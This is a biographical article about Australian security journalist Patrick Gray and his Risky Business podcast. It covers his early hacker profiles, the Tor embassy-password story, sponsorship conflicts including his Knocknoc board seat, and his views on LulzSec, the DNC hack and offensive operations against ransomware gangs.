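# Patrick Gray, Australian security journalist and founder of Risky Business

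## Early reporting and the start of the podcast, 2001 to 2008

Patrick Gray is an Australian journalist who has covered information security, the work of protecting computers, networks and data from intruders, since 2001. He founded Risky Business Media and is its chief executive and publisher. People in the field know him mostly as the presenter of Risky Business, a weekly podcast of news and interviews for security professionals, which he has hosted since February 2007. Spyscape's 2017 interview, *Patrick Gray*, describes the show as "much loved by hackers". In *Risky Business judged Australia's best technology audio program*, Gray told listeners that it had won an Australian award for technology audio three years running. He is not the Patrick Gray of the American firm Internet Security Systems, whom reporters quoted on security in the early 2000s.

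### From the news desk to freelancing

Gray trained as an electronics engineer and then, as he told Spyscape, "fell... backward into tech journalism". He had done community radio as a teenager and had known a lot of hackers at high school. Risky Business' *About* dates his first security stories to 2001. He worked on the news desk of ZDNet Australia, a technology news site, and went freelance in 2004, writing for the specialist site SecurityFocus, Wired.com, and two daily newspapers, The Age in Melbourne and The Sydney Morning Herald.

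A series from April 2004 gives a fair idea of Gray's early work. *Hackers* (Gray and Foo, 2004) introduced five profiles that ZDNet Australia published as "Hackers: Under the hood". Raven Alder, the first woman to give a technical presentation at the DefCon hacker conference, talked about how the scene treated women, and Kevin Mitnick described prison. The other three profiles were of Adrian Lamo, the "homeless hacker"; Brian Martin, known as Jericho, who co-founded the website Attrition.org; and Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, who wrote the Windows password cracker L0phtCrack. Gray and his colleague Fran Foo told readers who ran office networks that defending a network means understanding everyone who might attack it, whatever their motives.

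The profiles focus more on character than on technique. The one of Zatko, in ZDNet Australia's *Hackers* (2004), opens with a box listing details such as his marital status and first computer (a Tektronix 4051), then says that he refused on principle to give his age. In the same series, Lamo recalled working out at eight how to write to both sides of a floppy disk, and said that hacker culture had put him off once he met it. ZDNet Australia portrays Mitnick as a mild man who thought he had been punished too harshly for his mistakes. Whichever of Gray or Foo wrote a given profile, the series let hackers explain themselves at some length, which most newspapers did not.

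Gray wrote about Mitnick again that December, in The Age. In *Done the crime, now it's Mitnick's time*, Gray (2004) reported that the immigration department had taken five months to grant Mitnick a visa for a speaking and consulting trip. He introduced Mitnick as "the world's most notorious convicted cyber-criminal" and briefly described his sentence and the companies he broke into. Newspaper readers need that introduction, but it leaves less room for new material and is unnecessary for readers who work in security.

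### A podcast for the people who did the work

By early 2007 Gray was sick of writing the same old stuff "for a general IT audience", he told Spyscape, and he started a podcast to get into "the real nitty-gritty".

The first episode of Risky Business came out on 20 February 2007, ran for just under 29 minutes and had five guests. Munir Kotadia of ZDNet Australia went through the headlines, and Karl Hanmore of AusCERT, an Australian team that helps organisations respond to computer attacks, reviewed the week. Jeremiah Grossman talked about flaws in web applications, and Michael Rasmussen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, talked about compliance. The fifth guest represented the sponsor, the security company Cybertrust, and gave advice on avoiding the latest flaws in Microsoft Word. Each guest had less than six minutes on average, which left little time for detail. Later episodes usually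 had fewer guests and gave them longer, but they kept the basic order of news, feature interview and sponsor interview.

Risky Business was first hosted on ITRadio, an Australian site for technology podcasts at itradio.com.au. Gray made the fourth episode, dated 13 March 2007, at a conference for technology journalists on Queensland's Sunshine Coast and planned to make the fifth at the CeBIT trade fair in Hannover. Kotadia became his regular partner for the news segment. Adam Boileau, who later became co-host, had a smaller role in these early episodes, according to the notes published with them. He was a guest on episode 27 to explain Kiwicon, a new hacker conference in New Zealand, and filled in some weeks later when Kotadia was ill. The show's current archive, however, also lists him as a presenter of the early episodes.

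Risky Business depended on Gray. When he took a holiday that September, he left recorded material behind, and one episode shrank to under 17 minutes. In it, Eugene Kaspersky, founder of the Russian antivirus company, discussed whether he would let a government make his products ignore its spying software.

### The hack of the year

Gray kept writing for newspapers, and in November 2007 he told one story both in a newspaper and on the podcast. On 30 August, Dan Egerstad, a Swedish security consultant, had posted on his website the usernames and passwords of 100 email accounts belonging to embassies, ministries and human rights groups. He did not say how he had got them. Risky Business covered the leak as a news item in episode 29, in the week of the APEC summit in Sydney. On 7 September Egerstad explained that he had been running part of Tor.

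Tor is free software that hides where its users are connecting from. It passes their traffic through a chain of servers, called nodes, that volunteers run around the world. The user's computer wraps each message in several layers of encryption, and each node removes one. In her Wired report *Rogue Nodes Turn Tor Anonymizer Into Eavesdropper's Paradise*, Zetter (2007) explained what information is exposed at each node. The first node receives the user's internet address but cannot read the message or tell where it is going. A middle node can identify only the nodes immediately before and after it. The last node, called the exit node, removes the final layer of encryption and delivers the message to its destination.

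The exit node handles the message exactly as the user sent it. If the user and the destination encrypt their traffic themselves, as a bank's website and its customer do, the exit node handles only scrambled text. If they don't, whoever runs the exit node can read everything, including the password when a user logs in to a mail server. No change to Tor could prevent this, since the destination has to receive something it can read. *Embassy email accounts breached by unencrypted passwords* (2007), a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, called the exposure unavoidable but said that collecting email through Tor without encryption was inexcusable. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in *Lesson From Tor Hack* (2007) that "Tor anonymizes, nothing more," drawing a distinction between anonymity and privacy that users had missed.

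Egerstad needed no special skill to exploit this. He set up five of his own servers in Sweden, the United States and Asia as Tor nodes and examined the traffic leaving them. He told Zetter that about 95 percent of it was unencrypted. He then wrote a script to pick out email traffic containing government domains or words such as "embassy" and "military". The intercepted material included the correspondence of India's ambassador to China and a spreadsheet of passport numbers.

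Accounts differ on how many mailboxes Egerstad had gained access to. Zetter reported 200 to 250 for embassies and government agencies. In September, Schneier wrote of more than 1,000 corporate accounts on top of the published list. In November, the Sydney Morning Herald reported 1,000 "sensitive" accounts in *Police swoop on 'hacker of the year'* (Moses, 2007), so its figure probably includes companies as well as governments. All three accounts agree that Egerstad published 100 logins.

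Wired had reported the method, the main victims and the warning to Tor users two months before Gray's feature, "The hack of the year", ran in the technology pages of The Age and the Herald. The feature added the possibility that embassy staff had never used Tor, and that Egerstad had instead been watching spies who used it to cover their tracks while reading the embassies' mail with stolen passwords.

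Egerstad's exit nodes showed him passwords and mailboxes, but Tor hid who was logging in, so he could not tell whether they were the accounts' owners or intruders. He first assumed that governments had told their staff to use Tor, and on his blog he called the administrators responsible stupid. A reader of the blog thought this made little sense, and Raddatz took up the reader's argument in *Verschlüsselung und Nachdenken hilft*, a post on the German site netzpolitik.org. They argued that an administrator careless enough to allow weak passwords and unencrypted logins would hardly have heard of Tor, let alone told staff to use it, while an intruder had every reason to use it. On 20 September Schneier wrote that nobody really knew which explanation was right. By November Egerstad had changed his mind. Moses reported that he was confident other hackers were already in the accounts and that publishing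 the passwords had shut them out.

The idea was therefore circulating before Gray's feature, though there were reasons to doubt it. A commenter on Raddatz's post objected that a hacker able to steal a password would also know to encrypt the connection, but that objection fails wherever the mail server offered no encryption. A better reason for doubt is that Egerstad had told Zetter he also saw instant messages passing between workers. A spy reading a stolen mailbox does not produce those, so at least some of the traffic appears to have been the staff's own. Both staff and intruders may well have been on the network. But if even part of the list came from intruders, the story was now about espionage already under way rather than careless diplomats, which made it worth a newspaper's space in November.

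On the morning of Monday 12 November, at about the time the feature appeared, officers from Sweden's national criminal police and Security Police met Egerstad outside his home, searched it and took his computers and disks. They questioned him for about two hours and let him go. He said they had told him of pressure from other countries, according to Computerworld's *Swedish police raid 'embassy hacker'*. Computerworld also reported that police had confirmed he "was charged" with unauthorised computer access, which carried a fine or up to two years in prison, but Moses reported that no charges had been laid, as did Schneier (2007) in *Dan Egerstad Arrested*. Egerstad was probably a suspect, and "charged" a mistranslation. He argued that he had not broken into anything, because the passwords had come to his own servers. Schneier was not sure Egerstad had done anything wrong. Moses thought it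 unlikely that Gray's article had prompted the raid.

Gray had also recorded an interview with Egerstad for the podcast, on a line from Sweden, before the police came. Risky Business number 39 ran for 37 minutes, and its second guest, the American security consultant Sam Stover, who had no stake in the affair, gave his own view of Tor. The episode was online by 15 November, when Moses referred the Herald's readers to it for a detailed interview. Egerstad had more room on the podcast than in a newspaper feature to explain what he had done in his own words, and the listeners could judge whether it made sense. The recording also happened to preserve his account from before the interrogation, when he had no legal case to think about.

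### Zero-days, newsflashes and a new address

Other episodes from the ITRadio period were even further from what a newspaper would print. Episode 41 of Risky Business, from late 2007, covered a flaw in WPAD, a feature that lets computers find out automatically how to route their web traffic. An affected computer could request its instructions from an internet address outside its own organisation, and a stranger could register that address and steer the computer's traffic. Microsoft had no patch and attackers were already using the bug, which made it a zero-day, a flaw that has no fix when it becomes known or when someone first exploits it. Gray spent most of the episode on it and gave advice on limiting the damage, and ITRadio supplied listeners with detection rules for Snort, a program that watches networks for attacks.

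Gray responded even faster on 14 May 2008. Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, had fixed a fault in its random number generator overnight. The fault had made the cryptographic keys that Debian machines produced easy to guess. The fix did not repair keys already in use, so administrators had to replace them one by one. At four that afternoon, Risky Business released a nine-minute newsflash with H D Moore, a well-known American security researcher, whom Gray had reached by mobile phone in Texas. Moore was still building an attack that exploited the fault, and he expected it to break into an affected server in two and a half to six hours.

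Gray repeatedly covered the trade in software vulnerabilities. In mid-2007, after a Swiss company opened an auction site for them, he interviewed Rick Howard, whose employer also bought vulnerabilities. The following year, on Risky Business number 56, he asked Brett Moore why anyone would give away a bug that a buyer would pay for. Moore, the founder of Insomnia Security, was a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A few weeks later David Endler, who bought bugs for the security firm TippingPoint, explained that flaws in online services such as Salesforce.com put him in a difficult position because he did not want to be seen encouraging people to break the law to find them.

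The show stayed at ITRadio through 2008. Gray opened risky.biz, which now holds the whole archive back to the first episode, in March 2009, after two years and 100 editions. In *Welcome to Risky.biz!*, Gray (2009) promised news articles, forums, video and a second podcast, and admitted that business conditions were "sub-optimal". The hundredth episode announced the new address and featured Chris Wysopal discussing the revival of L0phtCrack, Zatko's old password cracker. The guest in the sponsor's slot was Brian Martin, who appeared as Jericho in the ZDNet profiles and was by then an analyst at Tenable Network Security.

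## From a one-person show to Risky Business Media

Gray ran Risky Business largely by himself for its first ten years. In 2017 he hired Tirryn Ferrier, now the commercial manager, who handles sponsorship sales and the design and scheduling of sponsors' campaigns. On its staff page, Risky Business credits Ferrier with helping Gray build the company from a "one-man-show". The page now lists eight people, most of whom write, edit or present.

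The newsletters came next. Brett Winterford was the founding editor of Seriously Risky Business, which covers government policy and intelligence, and worked for the company from 2020 to 2021, according to the publishing platform Ghost. Tom Uren, who writes it now, spent 15 years at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, and then worked at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank. Catalin Cimpanu, already a prolific security reporter, joined in 2022 to write a news digest, first called Risky Business News and now Risky Bulletin.

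Later arrivals had more varied backgrounds. Amberleigh Jack, the producer and editor, began as a music journalist and radio producer, and her brother Barnaby was a well-known hacker. Claire Aird, who reads the news bulletins, worked for Australia's public broadcasters, the ABC and SBS. James Wilson, who was on the weekly show by February 2026, was a software engineer and manager for more than 20 years. At Apple he led the teams behind Mail, Calendar and the systems that protect data in iCloud. The staff evidently work in different places, since they were all together for the first time in June 2024, when they recorded episode 753 of Gray's *Risky Business* at a retreat.

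### Adam Boileau and the third chair

Adam Boileau, who had explained the Kiwicon conference to listeners in 2007, became Gray's regular partner in the news segment while still working as a penetration tester. According to AUSCERT's *Adam Boileau* (2024), a security conference speaker biography, he had been hacking for 25 years. He had most recently run the security testing team at CyberCX New Zealand, and before that worked at Brett Moore's firm, Insomnia Security. He once auctioned an Oracle zero-day on stage to buy the researcher Silvio Cesare a steak dinner.

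Gray has not worked as a hacker, and he needed someone with that experience to tell listeners how much a reported attack mattered. In March 2026 the show's reading list included an Ars Technica article on AirSnitch, an attack that, according to its headline, bypassed Wi-Fi encryption in homes, offices and enterprises. Boileau complained on Risky Business that it was "three ethernets in a trenchcoat", apparently meaning a set of old wired-network tricks in disguise.

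For some years Boileau did the show while holding a senior job at CyberCX. By May 2024 AUSCERT was describing that job in the past tense, so he had probably moved to Risky Business. As technology editor he also edited Risky Bulletin and checked all of the company's coverage for technical accuracy.

Boileau's weekly run ended in mid-2026. Guests had sat in for him on some episodes that June. He was back for episode 844, but for the next two Gray and Wilson brought in Chris Krebs, the former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, and Pete Ranks, formerly of the CIA. When Boileau returned for episode 847 in August, Risky Business introduced him as a "bearded man of leisure". He was a guest again on episode 854 in September. The company now calls him "co-host at large" and Wilson technology editor. Boileau's new title also appears on episodes from 2025, so it can't be used to date the change.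 The company gave no reason for the change in its episode notes.

Gray and Wilson now share the news segment with a different guest most weeks. In the 18 episodes from 845 to 862, 14 people joined them, including Boileau. Several had run government agencies or corporate security departments and know things about them that a penetration tester would not. But the show no longer has the same sceptical tester every week. Wilson knows a great deal about how large systems work, but he spent his career building them.

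Some guests also have business ties to the show. Robby Winchester, the guest on episode 852, works for SpecterOps, a penetration testing firm that sponsored episodes 846 and 859. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, was the guest on episode 849. Two years earlier he had appeared in a sponsor interview for Island, a browser maker he had invested in. The notes to the relevant episodes show both men's connections, but only someone who followed the show for a while would put them together.

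### What the company publishes

The weekly show now runs for about an hour, and the company has built shorter, narrower products around it. Cimpanu publishes Risky Bulletin three times a week, and Aird reads a podcast version that lasts between seven and eleven minutes. It gives a plain summary of breaches, arrests and software flaws for people who need the news but have little time. Risky Business' *Podcasts* page lists one edition of under ten minutes that included the end of Intel's cash rewards for reported bugs, a €95 million bank fraud and a $350 million theft from a cryptocurrency exchange.

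Seriously Risky Business is for readers more interested in what governments do about hacking. Uren writes it and Gray has edited it. In the accompanying podcast, Uren or a colleague discusses one or two of the week's subjects for about 15 minutes. Uren also presents Between Two Nerds with The Grugq, a pseudonymous independent security researcher. They spend about half an hour on a single question, such as why a state's hackers might accept clumsy but plentiful attacks.

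Wilson has his own interview series, Risky Business Features, which had begun by February 2026. Each episode is devoted to one practitioner. In *Mythos and 0day*, Wilson (2026) interviewed Jamieson O'Reilly, who has been hacking into organisations for more than a decade, for 33 minutes about how a new AI model might affect that work.

How the World Got Owned, a documentary series by Gray and Jack, is closer to Gray's profiles for ZDNet Australia, in which hackers also told their own stories. For the first part, on the 1990s, Gray and Jack interviewed Jeff Moss, who founded the DefCon conference; Kevin Poulsen, a hacker who became a journalist; and Chris Wysopal, a member of the hacker group L0pht. The stories cover the friendly early scene and young men on the run from the FBI. The company made the series in partnership with SentinelOne, which sells security software.

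### How sponsors pay for it

The money comes from sponsors, nearly all of which sell security products or services. Decibel, an American venture capital fund that Gray advises, put his podcasts at more than 200,000 downloads a month in 2025. Gray told the fund that "a crazy amount of CISOs" listen. Sponsors pay to reach this audience because a CISO, or chief information security officer, runs an organisation's security and has a large say in what it buys.

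The basic sponsorship is an interview in the weekly show, an arrangement that began with Cybertrust on the first episode. One company sponsors each episode and is named in the notes, and Gray or Wilson interviews someone the company has put forward. The 14 weekly shows from 849 to 862 had 14 different sponsors. Some guests talk about research rather than a product. On Risky Business number 862, Tom Stacey of the software firm PortSwigger explained how he and a colleague had turned a seemingly low-risk flaw in websites into a serious one. On the previous episode, the founder of Socket, which repairs flawed software packages, described the service he sells. A listener with no budget for such services would get more out of Stacey's interview.

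A company that wants more time can buy a Soap Box, an episode of roughly half an hour with no news and no other guest, usually presented by Gray. Soap Box is an old and steady part of the business, and the edition of 20 February 2026 was number 104. In a third format, Snake Oilers, three vendors pitch their products in turn, for about 15 minutes each. Listeners can tell from the name, a joke at the vendors' expense, that they are about to hear sales pitches. Gray puts both formats on the same feed as the weekly show, so people who subscribe for the news get the pitches too. There are also shorter sponsored interviews on the Risky Bulletin feed and product demonstrations on YouTube.

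Sponsorship creates a conflict of interest for Gray, because the companies that pay him make products he should be judging, and some of them will one day have a flaw or a breach to report. He told Decibel in an interview that he deals with this by choosing his sponsors. He saw in the early 2000s that the old media business was in trouble, and he decided to work with companies "whose technical approaches I respected" and refuse advertising from those he did not believe in. He also said that ten times as many vendors want to advertise as he has space for, and that the show's influence depends on people trusting it.

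The surplus of advertisers is the best part of this defence. If ten companies want every slot, Gray can risk offending one of them, and with a new sponsor each week no single company has much influence over him. The episode notes provide a little evidence for this. In February 2026 Risky Business (2026) linked to an article accusing Persona, an identity verification firm, of having helped to build "an identity surveillance machine", and to another on Persona's denial that it worked with US immigration authorities. In April Persona sponsored episode 832. Either the firm had already booked the slot in February, in which case the show publicised an accusation against a paying client, or it booked later and the publicity did not put it off.

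Choosing sponsors he respects is a weaker safeguard. It keeps out products Gray thinks are useless, but it also makes an advertisement something like a recommendation, because listeners who trust his judgment will assume he has vetted the sponsor. If the product turned out badly, he would have to admit a mistake. The safeguard also doesn't help much when the sponsor is a friend. H D Moore, the guest on the Debian newsflash, later founded runZero, which finds the devices connected to a network. By 2025 Gray had helped Moore's team with its marketing message. In June 2026 runZero sponsored episode 841, and two weeks later the show congratulated Moore on selling the company to Accenture. In November, episode 861 covered one of Moore's experiments as news. Moore was a well-known researcher long before he was a sponsor, and his work would probably have been news on any security podcast. But he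 and Gray have so many connections that even Gray might find it hard to say which one got Moore on air.

### Knocknoc

With most sponsors, Gray's interest ends with the fee. With Knocknoc, a Sydney security company, it went a good deal further.

Knocknoc's software links single sign-on, the system that lets staff log in once for all their applications, to the firewall, which decides which outside computers may connect. Most large organisations already have both. When a user signs in on a Knocknoc page, the software adds that user's internet address to the firewall's list of permitted addresses. Computers at other addresses cannot connect to the protected system, which makes a flaw in a file server or remote access device much harder for attackers to exploit. The software does not repair the flaw, and someone who has taken over a legitimate user's computer or login may still get through.

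Two of Knocknoc's founders, Dave Kempe and Andy Foster, had built the first version of its product for an Australian broadcaster. In Decibel's *Knocknoc*, they say they approached Gray in early 2024 and that he inspired them to make something they could sell to anyone. In March 2025 Decibel led Knocknoc's seed round, its first substantial outside investment. Knocknoc appointed Gray, by then an adviser to Decibel, to its board. In the company's announcement, published in CPO Magazine as *Knocknoc Raises Seed Funding to Scale Its Just-In-Time Network Access Control Technology* (2025), he called the product "simple, quick to implement".

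Gray then presented a Soap Box with Knocknoc's chief executive, Adam Pointon. In the notes to *Knocknoc glues your SSO to your firewalls for Just-in-Time network access*, Risky Business disclosed that Gray had helped Knocknoc raise the money through Decibel, that he advised the fund and that he sat on Knocknoc's board. The disclosure of his roles was clear and prominent, but it did not cover whether he owned shares in Knocknoc or took a fee as a director. In its investment announcement, Decibel directed readers to Gray's podcast to hear him discuss the product.

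Gray interviewed Pointon in two more sponsored slots that year, *Making Zero Trust work with non-critical, crappy applications* (2025) in July and *Why you're probably doing Zero Trust wrong* (2025) in October. Knocknoc sponsored the weekly show on 18 February 2026, and Pointon returned on 14 August for another Soap Box, *Zero Trust(ish) Networks* (2026). Zero Trust is the principle that a network should check every user and device each time, even those already inside it. Few organisations have rebuilt everything this way. According to the episode notes, "Patrick and Adam pitch something in the middle", which is to apply the principle to the riskiest systems and leave the rest for later.

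This is sensible advice, and a security manager could follow it with another company's product. It is also the case for buying Knocknoc, and Gray, the interviewer, was making it alongside the seller. His account of his independence holds up in one respect, since he plainly believes in the product. But a sponsored interview is useful to listeners mainly because a knowledgeable outsider asks the awkward questions, and Gray is not an outsider because, as a director of Knocknoc, he has a legal duty to act in its interests.

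The company labelled the August episode a Soap Box "brought to you by Knocknoc", which made clear that it was not news and that Knocknoc had paid Risky Business. But neither the label nor the notes to the February and August episodes mentioned that Gray had joined Knocknoc's board, as the March 2025 notes had. If he still held the seat, a new listener deciding whether to buy the product had more reason to want to know that than the sponsor's name.

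The news segment raises a subtler difficulty, because each Fortinet bug Gray discussed there was also an argument for Knocknoc, which offers to hide Fortinet's devices, among others, from attackers. Gray and Boileau had a running joke about flaws in security equipment. The notes to Risky Business number 803 read "There's always a Fortinet bug!" in August 2025, when Gray had been on Knocknoc's board for five months. The bugs were real, other reporters covered them, and Gray had good reason to keep bringing them up.

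## Judgments on hackers and states, and his standing in the industry

Gray believed long before he joined Knocknoc's board that much of what organisations call security doesn't work, and the running joke about Fortinet is based on that belief. He said so most bluntly in June 2011, in an essay about LulzSec, a small hacking group that was then announcing a new victim every few days.

### LulzSec

LulzSec's name comes from "lulz", internet slang for laughs, usually at someone else's expense. According to *Why LulzSec went on the Attack* (2011), the group seemed to have six to eight members. In 50 days they attacked Sony, the CIA, the US Senate and Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, among others. They leaked hundreds of thousands of passwords and gained more than 250,000 Twitter followers before disbanding on 25 June.

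Gray published *Why we secretly love LulzSec* (2011) on risky.biz while the group was still carrying out attacks and had about 96,000 followers. He wrote that he had been warning people for ten years against using insecure computers to keep secrets, do business or run infrastructure, but "No one who mattered listened." Executives took the warnings for scaremongering and trusted their antivirus subscriptions. Now a few people were breaking into some of the world's most powerful organisations for fun, and Gray wrote that all readers needed to know about computer security was that "there isn't any". He thought security professionals enjoyed the attacks, though they would deny it, because they could now say "I told you so."

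His evidence did not fully support his conclusion. A writer for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, objected that LulzSec had proved only that insecure networks exist. LulzSec had got into Sony through a single SQL injection, a basic trick in which the attacker enters database commands into a website's input, and had found the data unencrypted. Such an easy break-in is weak evidence about companies that had taken more care. Gray mentioned better evidence only in passing. Attackers, probably Chinese, had stolen plans from American defence companies, and RSA, a security company, had just admitted that its login tokens were compromised, even though these companies had strong reasons to protect themselves.

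The SANS writer also compared the work to guarding a bank, where the guard is expected to keep the risk at a level the business can accept, not to stop every robbery. Gray distrusted that reasoning. Later that month he wrote about Distribute.IT, a Melbourne web hosting company whose attackers had erased customers' data and the backups. He argued that managers accept such risks because they assume the business will recover from any attack that succeeds. The bank comparison does not fit this case, since the attack threatened Distribute.IT's survival in a way that a robbery does not threaten a bank's. But ordinary care might have saved the company, which had kept no offline backups.

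The essay spread well beyond the security industry. On 14 June Boing Boing (2011) called it "widely-circulated", and *Security Analyst Explains Why We Love Lulzsec*, in the games magazine The Escapist, quoted long passages from it. Gamers had a particular interest because an earlier attack on Sony's PlayStation Network had exposed their details. Green (2011), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love LulzSec*, used Gray's argument to blame Sony rather than the hackers, but added that the hackers were not the good guys either.

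Gray's essay said that the infrastructure would not change and that people would have to get used to it. Boing Boing summarized it as saying nearly the opposite, that LulzSec was making governments and large companies take security seriously. Adrian Seccombe, a former corporate security chief, did make that hopeful case in iTnews' *LulzSec proves security's no joke*, saying that company boards did not want their companies to be next. He said so openly, which is slight evidence against Gray's use of "secretly".

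Others in the profession disapproved. Chester Wisniewski of the antivirus company Sophos told Silicon UK that there were responsible ways to tell a business its website was insecure without putting innocent people at risk. His colleague Graham Cluley took the same view. In *No, the LulzSec hackers weren't noble*, published in May 2013, he answered the group's admirers in general, arguing that exposing the private information of members of the public was neither cool nor funny. He had already conceded, in International Business Times UK's *Stratfor Hack Hindsight*, that high-profile hacks had made security a higher priority for many companies, but he did not think this justified them.

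Gray had not claimed that it did; he was explaining why his colleagues were laughing. But the essay's worst fault is that it omits the people whose passwords LulzSec had published. Gray was more careful in practice. Within weeks, an Australian consultant, Daniel Grzelak, found the email addresses and readable passwords of 300,000 customers of Groupon's Indian subsidiary on the open internet and asked Risky Business what to do. The site contacted Groupon's chief executive, and the company took the database down at once.

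Cluley recalled in *The media chums up with LulzSec hackers once again* that Hector Monsegur, one of LulzSec's founders, had secretly become an FBI informant and helped the bureau identify the others. According to Future Intelligence, an English court sentenced four members, with jail terms of up to about two and a half years. Gray's complaint that nobody listened is now dated. By 2017 he was telling Spyscape that "cyber is dinner table conversation everywhere".

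### The Democratic National Committee

Unlike LulzSec, most intruders don't claim responsibility for their hacks, so someone else has to judge from the evidence who carried them out, which is called attribution. The best-known case of Gray's career is the 2016 theft of emails and documents from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. He told Spyscape that covering it was "absolutely, 100%" his best or most interesting work experience.

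Gray said the DNC hack "just screamed Russia" to him as soon as he read the report by CrowdStrike, the security company that investigated the break-in. He said he knew what it looked like when a teenager tricked a politician or senior official into giving up a password, and that this "didn't fit the mould". The comparison was natural, because a British teenager had got into the CIA director's private email only the year before.

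Gray dated CrowdStrike's report to July 2016, but the company published it on 14 June. He was probably thinking of WikiLeaks, which released the stolen emails on 22 July, just before the party's convention. The error matters a little because blaming Russia would have been bolder in June, when the public knew of a break-in of the kind many intelligence services attempt and the case against Russia rested on CrowdStrike's technical findings. By late July, a leak timed to damage one side in an election had made a motive much easier to see.

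The day after CrowdStrike's report, someone using the name Guccifer 2.0 claimed to have carried out the hack alone and posted some of the documents as proof. Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate, said the culprit might be Russia, China or somebody sitting on a bed. Gray called the disinformation about the case "outrageous".

The official findings support his judgment. In January 2017 the US intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had taken the emails and passed them to WikiLeaks. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve GRU officers by name and alleged that they had created Guccifer 2.0. Russia denies involvement, and no jury has tested the evidence because none of the twelve has stood trial, but it is far more detailed than anything Gray could have had in 2016.

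It is harder to say how much credit Gray deserves. He had CrowdStrike's analysis, and his contribution was to recognise that it was sound when many people had political reasons to doubt it. His account of that moment also dates from 2017, when the US government had already publicly blamed Russia. He told Spyscape that the show had been around long enough to "make those calls and not get laughed at". That is true, but a long record makes people take a judgment seriously without making it correct. Alperovitch, who announced CrowdStrike's finding, has since sat in on the show's news segment.

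### "Release the hounds"

Gray published on his own site a reply to the LulzSec essay by Haroon Meer, who runs the South African security company Thinkst. Meer quoted the security veteran Marcus Ranum, who had warned in 2000 that public anger at hackers would bring clumsy laws and controls on security tools. Meer expected governments to go on the offensive against attackers, and feared that this would do more harm than the attacks themselves. By about 2019, Gray was asking governments to go on the offensive against one kind of attacker.

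He had in mind ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organisation's files and demand money. Police can trace a gang but cannot arrest people another state protects. In a podcast with Krebs and Alex Stamos, a corporate security chief, Gray discussed what Risky Business describes as the Kremlin's use of ransomware to annoy the West. Gray and Boileau therefore wanted intelligence agencies and the military to mount offensive cyber operations against the gangs, meaning hacking by or for a government to disrupt or spy on an adversary. The show called this "release the hounds".

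The earliest full treatment of the idea appears to be Risky Business' *Feature Podcast* of 28 May 2020, in which Gray said that he and Boileau had been talking about it "for the last year or so". He discussed it with Bobby Chesney, a co-founder of the national security site Lawfare, and then asked Mieke Eoyang of the think tank Third Way how ordinary law enforcement might do better. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the extra time.

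Uren (2022), in *ASD Enters the Ransomware Suppression Business*, a newsletter that Gray edited, explains how such operations could work. Gang members know one another only by pseudonyms, talk through messaging apps and build trust over years. An agency that gets into those conversations can cut key people off from one another, or make them suspect that a partner is cheating or informing. It doesn't need to arrest anyone to do this, and Uren doubts that it would take the rarest skills.

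The main argument against offensive operations is that gangs re-form. In 2021 two operations drove the gang REvil offline. In a *Lawfare* article that year for the Silverado Policy Accelerator, Alperovitch and Ian Ward called it "too simplistic" to conclude that offensive operations work. Their caution proved justified a year later, when criminals stole the personal details of 9.7 million people from the Australian health insurer Medibank and published some patients' records, including a file on abortions. Investigators believed the group was an offshoot of REvil.

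The Medibank hack also prompted the response Gray had been asking for. In November 2022 Australia assigned 100 people from the Australian Signals Directorate and the federal police to a permanent operation against ransomware groups. Gray and Boileau titled that week's show, *Risky Business #685*, "Australia releases the hounds, and it might just work". Uren was hopeful too, though he expected the operation to disrupt the worst gangs rather than end ransomware. He had worked for the directorate, so he knew what it could do and was perhaps inclined to think well of it.

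Gray argued early for an offensive response to major ransomware attacks and gave the policy a catchy name, the "Hounds Doctrine", but officials had reached it by themselves. Britain set up its National Cyber Force, which can attack criminal targets, in April 2020 after two years of planning, according to Winterford (2020) in *Srsly Risky Biz*. That planning began before Gray and Boileau took up the cause. An Australian minister said in June 2021 that the country was already "counter punching" through the signals directorate, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Doorstop Interview Australian Cyber Security Centre, Canberra ACT* (2021). When Britain, the Netherlands and Australia all promised an offensive response in October 2021, Gray and Boileau announced in *Risky Business #642* that the three had embraced the doctrine.

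The results so far are mixed. Cimpanu (2024) reported in *AU, UK, US sanction Russian behind Medibank ransomware attack* that the three countries had imposed sanctions on a Russian over the attack in January 2024. The podcast's notes that week said the hounds had caught their man, which overstated the result, because the sanctions identified him but did not jail him. In *Law Enforcement Is Finally Making Progress on Ransomware*, Uren (2025) thought that the ransomware trade might at last be suffering real damage. He credited law enforcement, including a campaign called Operation Endgame, which supports Eoyang's side of the 2020 discussion at least as much as Gray's.

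The debate has since moved to whether private companies should join in. American law forbids them to hack back at their attackers. Stener notes in *Delegating Hacking Back* that Congress has twice declined to change this because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy and legal immunity. Stener proposes using contractors with security clearances instead. Jack and Uren (2025) said in an October episode of *Srsly Risky Biz* that using private companies against ransomware gangs and cryptocurrency scammers made a lot of sense. Gray was not on that episode, but he edited the newsletter it was based on, Uren's *America's Private Sector Is Hacking for Godot*. In 2026 a former FBI cyber official told lawmakers that ransomware attacks that force hospitals to turn patients away should fall within the legal definition of terrorism, according to MeriTalk's *Ex FBI Cyber Official Proposes Terrorism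 Designations for Hospital Ransomware Attacks*. She also thought the president's recent order on cybercrime widened the government's options.

Of Congress's three worries, Gray's own record is relevant to attribution. CrowdStrike quickly and correctly identified who hacked the DNC, which shows that a private company can identify an attacker. But criminals often work through other people's hijacked computers, and a contractor that attacks the wrong machine could knock out a hospital. That mistake is more serious than naming the wrong culprit in a report, which a company can correct.

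### Awards, talks and guests

The Australian IT Journalism Awards' *Past Winners & Livestream* lists eight wins for Gray or his podcast at the awards, known in the trade as the Lizzies. Gray was best new technology journalist in 2004, the year of the ZDNet Australia profiles, and best security journalist in 2017, and he received the Pioneer of IT Media award in 2023. Risky Business was best audio program in 2010, 2011, 2012 and 2024. In 2010 it also won best title, which had gone to The Australian Financial Review the year before. The awards had no audio category from 2017 to 2022, which partly explains the long gap between the podcast's audio prizes.

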